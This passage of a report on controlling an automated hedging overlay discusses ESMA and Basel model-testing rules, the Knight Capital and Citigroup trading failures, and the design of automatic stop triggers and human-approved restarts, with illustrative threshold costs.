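A hard block can also stop a trade that the fund needs. Closing an overlay of −0.50 takes $50 million of purchases, five times the daily limit. In exceptional circumstances, the regulation lets a firm override the block for that trade only, after the risk function has verified the trade and a designated person has authorised it. A fund that may need to close its overlay quickly should agree with its broker beforehand who would verify and authorise the trade.

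ESMA mostly applies the same rules to AI. It says that retraining a model or changing the logic of a kill switch may call for new tests. A firm that outsources its trading algorithm must keep the power to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

### The Basel tests as a precedent

Banks already lose permission to use a model when its results are bad enough. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, sets out when a bank may use its own model to calculate the capital it must hold against trading losses. The model forecasts value-at-risk (VaR), here a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Each day with a larger loss counts as an exception.

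A further test compares two versions of a desk's daily profit, one from the risk model and one from the desk's pricing systems. It measures how closely the two series correlate in rank and how much their distributions differ.

| Measure over 250 trading days | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions for the whole bank | 0–4 | 5–9 | 10 or more |
| Rank correlation of the two profit series | Above 0.80 | 0.70–0.80 | Below 0.70 |
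| Largest gap between their cumulative distributions | Below 0.09 | 0.09–0.12 | Above 0.12 |

In the profit test, a desk is green only if both measures are green, and red if either is red. A desk must switch to a standard formula for its capital if it is red, or if in a year it has more than 12 exceptions, or more than 30 against a looser forecast that losses should exceed on 2.5% of days. For the whole bank, exceptions raise a multiplier in the capital calculation from 1.5 in the green zone to 1.70–1.92 in amber and 2.00 in red. In the red zone, the supervisor may also ban the model.

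The amber zone exists because 250 days are too few to separate good models from bad ones reliably. If exceptions are independent, an accurate model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone in a year and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching red. A poor model that has exceptions on 3% of days has an 87% chance of leaving green and a 22% chance of reaching red. A threshold of five exceptions catches most poor models but also some good ones, so the penalty in the amber zone is mild.

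Several details are worth copying:

- A day on which the bank can't calculate its profit or its forecast counts as an exception, so nobody benefits from missing data.
- A red desk can return only when its profit test is green and it has met the limits on exceptions over the past 12 months.
- According to the Basel Committee, the unit that runs the tests must be independent of the trading desks and report directly to senior management.
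- If market stress makes accurate models fail at several banks at once, supervisors may let desks keep using them, provided the banks update them quickly.

The fund can't see other firms' policies, but it could apply the last idea by checking whether a conventional hedge failed at the same time.

A hedging policy differs from a bank's VaR model, however, in what the tests measure and what happens after a failure. A VaR model makes a daily forecast that is right or wrong, with a known error rate, but a hedging policy makes no forecast, and a sensible hedge loses money about half the time. The profit test also holds the previous day's positions fixed, so it can't show whether the desk traded well. A bank that loses permission to use its model can keep the same positions and hold more capital against them, whereas disabling a hedging policy immediately changes how the fund is hedged. A year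 is also far too long to wait for evidence when the fault is in today's order.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how quickly such a fault can become a disaster. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into slices, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function used a counter to detect when an order was complete, and Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

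On 1 August, orders meant for the new code activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending slices without detecting that the original orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short positions of $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop the trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the open, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, Knight would have passed the limit in about a second, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits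 or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system. The staff looked for the cause while the program kept trading, and one attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

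Knight did have the right safeguard elsewhere, in one of its trading groups, where some strategies shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. The firm had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a desk accidentally quoted prices based on test data, but it fixed only that system and didn't check whether others could send bad orders.

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but an input error created one worth $444 billion, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The bank's controls blocked part of the basket. The trader overrode a pop-up listing warnings about the rest, and the system didn't require the trader to scroll through them all first. An execution algorithm then sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Some European share indices fell sharply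 for a few minutes.

A hard limit on total order value, connected to the program that sent the orders, would have prevented most of the damage at both Knight and Citigroup. Knight needed an automatic stop because people were too slow to intervene, while Citigroup's also had to be one that a person couldn't override with a click.

### Stopping by rule or by judgement

These cases strongly support blocking bad orders automatically, but they are much weaker evidence for automatically disabling a hedging policy after a bad month. Both firms faced obvious errors that unfolded within minutes, and neither had to decide whether a plausible hedge had stopped working. A daily overlay leaves hours for that decision.

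Supporters of automatic shut-offs worry that managers will react too slowly or feel pressure to keep the policy running. A manager who has defended the policy to an investment committee may keep waiting for another month of data, and a rule fixed in advance removes that temptation. Opponents argue that a rule can catch only the failures its designers thought of, and that market conditions often trigger alarms when the hedge is most valuable. The Basel Committee's exception for market-wide stress shows that even a strict rule may need someone with the authority to suspend it.

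Requiring a person to approve every trade is a poor compromise. If the policy proposes a trade each day and develops a serious fault once in five years, the approver will see about 1,250 sound proposals for each faulty one and will soon approve them out of habit. The approver also cannot easily tell whether a proposal of −0.40 is a sensible response to 240 inputs.

Regulators have begun to share these doubts. Breeden has questioned whether people can realistically check every action by an AI agent. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered retaining overall accountability more important. For the fund, that would mean making one named person accountable for the limits, the triggers and each restart.

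Under the EU's repeated-execution throttle, a program switches the system off and a person switches it back on, which seems sensible. The fund could go further and let the trader, the risk department or an automatic trigger stop new orders, but require the risk department's approval to resume. The fund would then miss some hedging after a mistaken stop, but it would take two failures to restart by mistake. A person should still decide what to do with the existing position unless the fund has agreed on a fallback beforehand.

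The person who approves a restart must be able to refuse it. ESMA doesn't regard the head of a trading desk as independent of its traders, and it doubts that an IT department has the power to challenge them. Knight left both repairs and the decision to resume trading to its technology team. Zhang makes operations and model risk staff jointly responsible for S3 incidents, which is reasonable if operations staff repair the solver and model risk staff decide when trading resumes.

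Researchers could test these arrangements by putting experienced risk managers through simulated crises, some with planted faults. One group would rely on automatic triggers alone, another would make every decision itself, and a third would control restarts after automatic stops. The best measure would be the fund's total loss, because counting the faults caught would leave out the damage from unnecessary stops.

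### Triggers for the overlay

The table applies these ideas to the fund. The thresholds are illustrations, and the fund should adjust them by replaying its own data.

| Trigger | Automatic response | Who decides next | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's weights or settings don't match the approved version | Block orders and hold the position | Risk department | The approved version reproduces a logged decision |
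| An input is missing or too old | Hold for a day, then move to the fallback in small steps | Risk department, with the data team | Two days of complete data |
| An order exceeds $10 million, or the program sends a third order in one day | Reject it, cancel open orders and disable the program | Risk department | Positions match the broker's records and staff have found the cause |
| Estimated trading cost exceeds 100 basis points | Liquidity halt | A named person, if it lasts five days | Cost falls below the restart threshold |
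| The daily limit binds five days in a row | Alert only | Portfolio manager and risk department | None |
| The overlay does $1 million worse than a constant −0.30 over 20 trading days | Narrow the band to between −0.45 and −0.25 | Investment committee, within two days | A replay finds no fault, or a repaired policy passes its tests |

The version and order checks should almost never go off by mistake, so they can have drastic responses. The last trigger is much less reliable, because a sound policy will sometimes do worse than a constant hedge.

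Suppose the policy's hedge typically differs from the constant one by 0.15 and the index typically moves 1% a day. The difference between their daily results then has a standard deviation of about $150,000, or $671,000 over 20 days. Assume that a sound policy matches the constant hedge on average, that a faulty one loses $50,000 a day against it, and that the fund checks the total every 20 trading days. If results follow a bell curve and one fault occurs every five years, the choice of threshold has these effects:

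| Loss that sets off the trigger | False alarms a year | Average days to catch the fault | Average loss by then | Yearly cost if a false alarm costs $54,000 | Yearly cost if it costs $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.75 million | 1.6 | 31 | $1.5 million | $0.40 million | $1.13 million |
| $1 million | 0.85 | 40 | $2.0 million | $0.45 million | $0.83 million |
| $1.5 million | 0.16 | 88 | $4.4 million | $0.89 million | $0.96 million |

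The lower figure for a false alarm is the cost of trading $15 million of futures and later reversing the trade, at 18 basis points each way. The higher figure adds the loss from a 3% fall in the index while the fund is missing $15 million of its hedge. The tightest threshold is best when false alarms are cheap, but if they are expensive, the fund should wait for stronger evidence and accept a larger loss from a real fault.

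The fund can therefore set an earlier alarm when the response is milder. It can narrow the policy's band on weak evidence, much as a bank supervisor acts on weak evidence in the amber zone, but it needs to be nearly certain before it closes the whole overlay. ESMA expects firms to count how often their order checks go off and to use the counts when they revise the limits. The fund could do the same with its alarms. Four alarms in a year at the $1 million threshold, all apparently false, would suggest that the fund had underestimated the normal variation.

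The fault in this example is also large, since $50,000 a day is $12.5 million a year, or an eighth of the holding. A fault a quarter of that size would take about 150 trading days on average to set off the $1 million trigger. The fund is more likely to catch small faults by replaying logged decisions and checking its data than by waiting for losses to add up.
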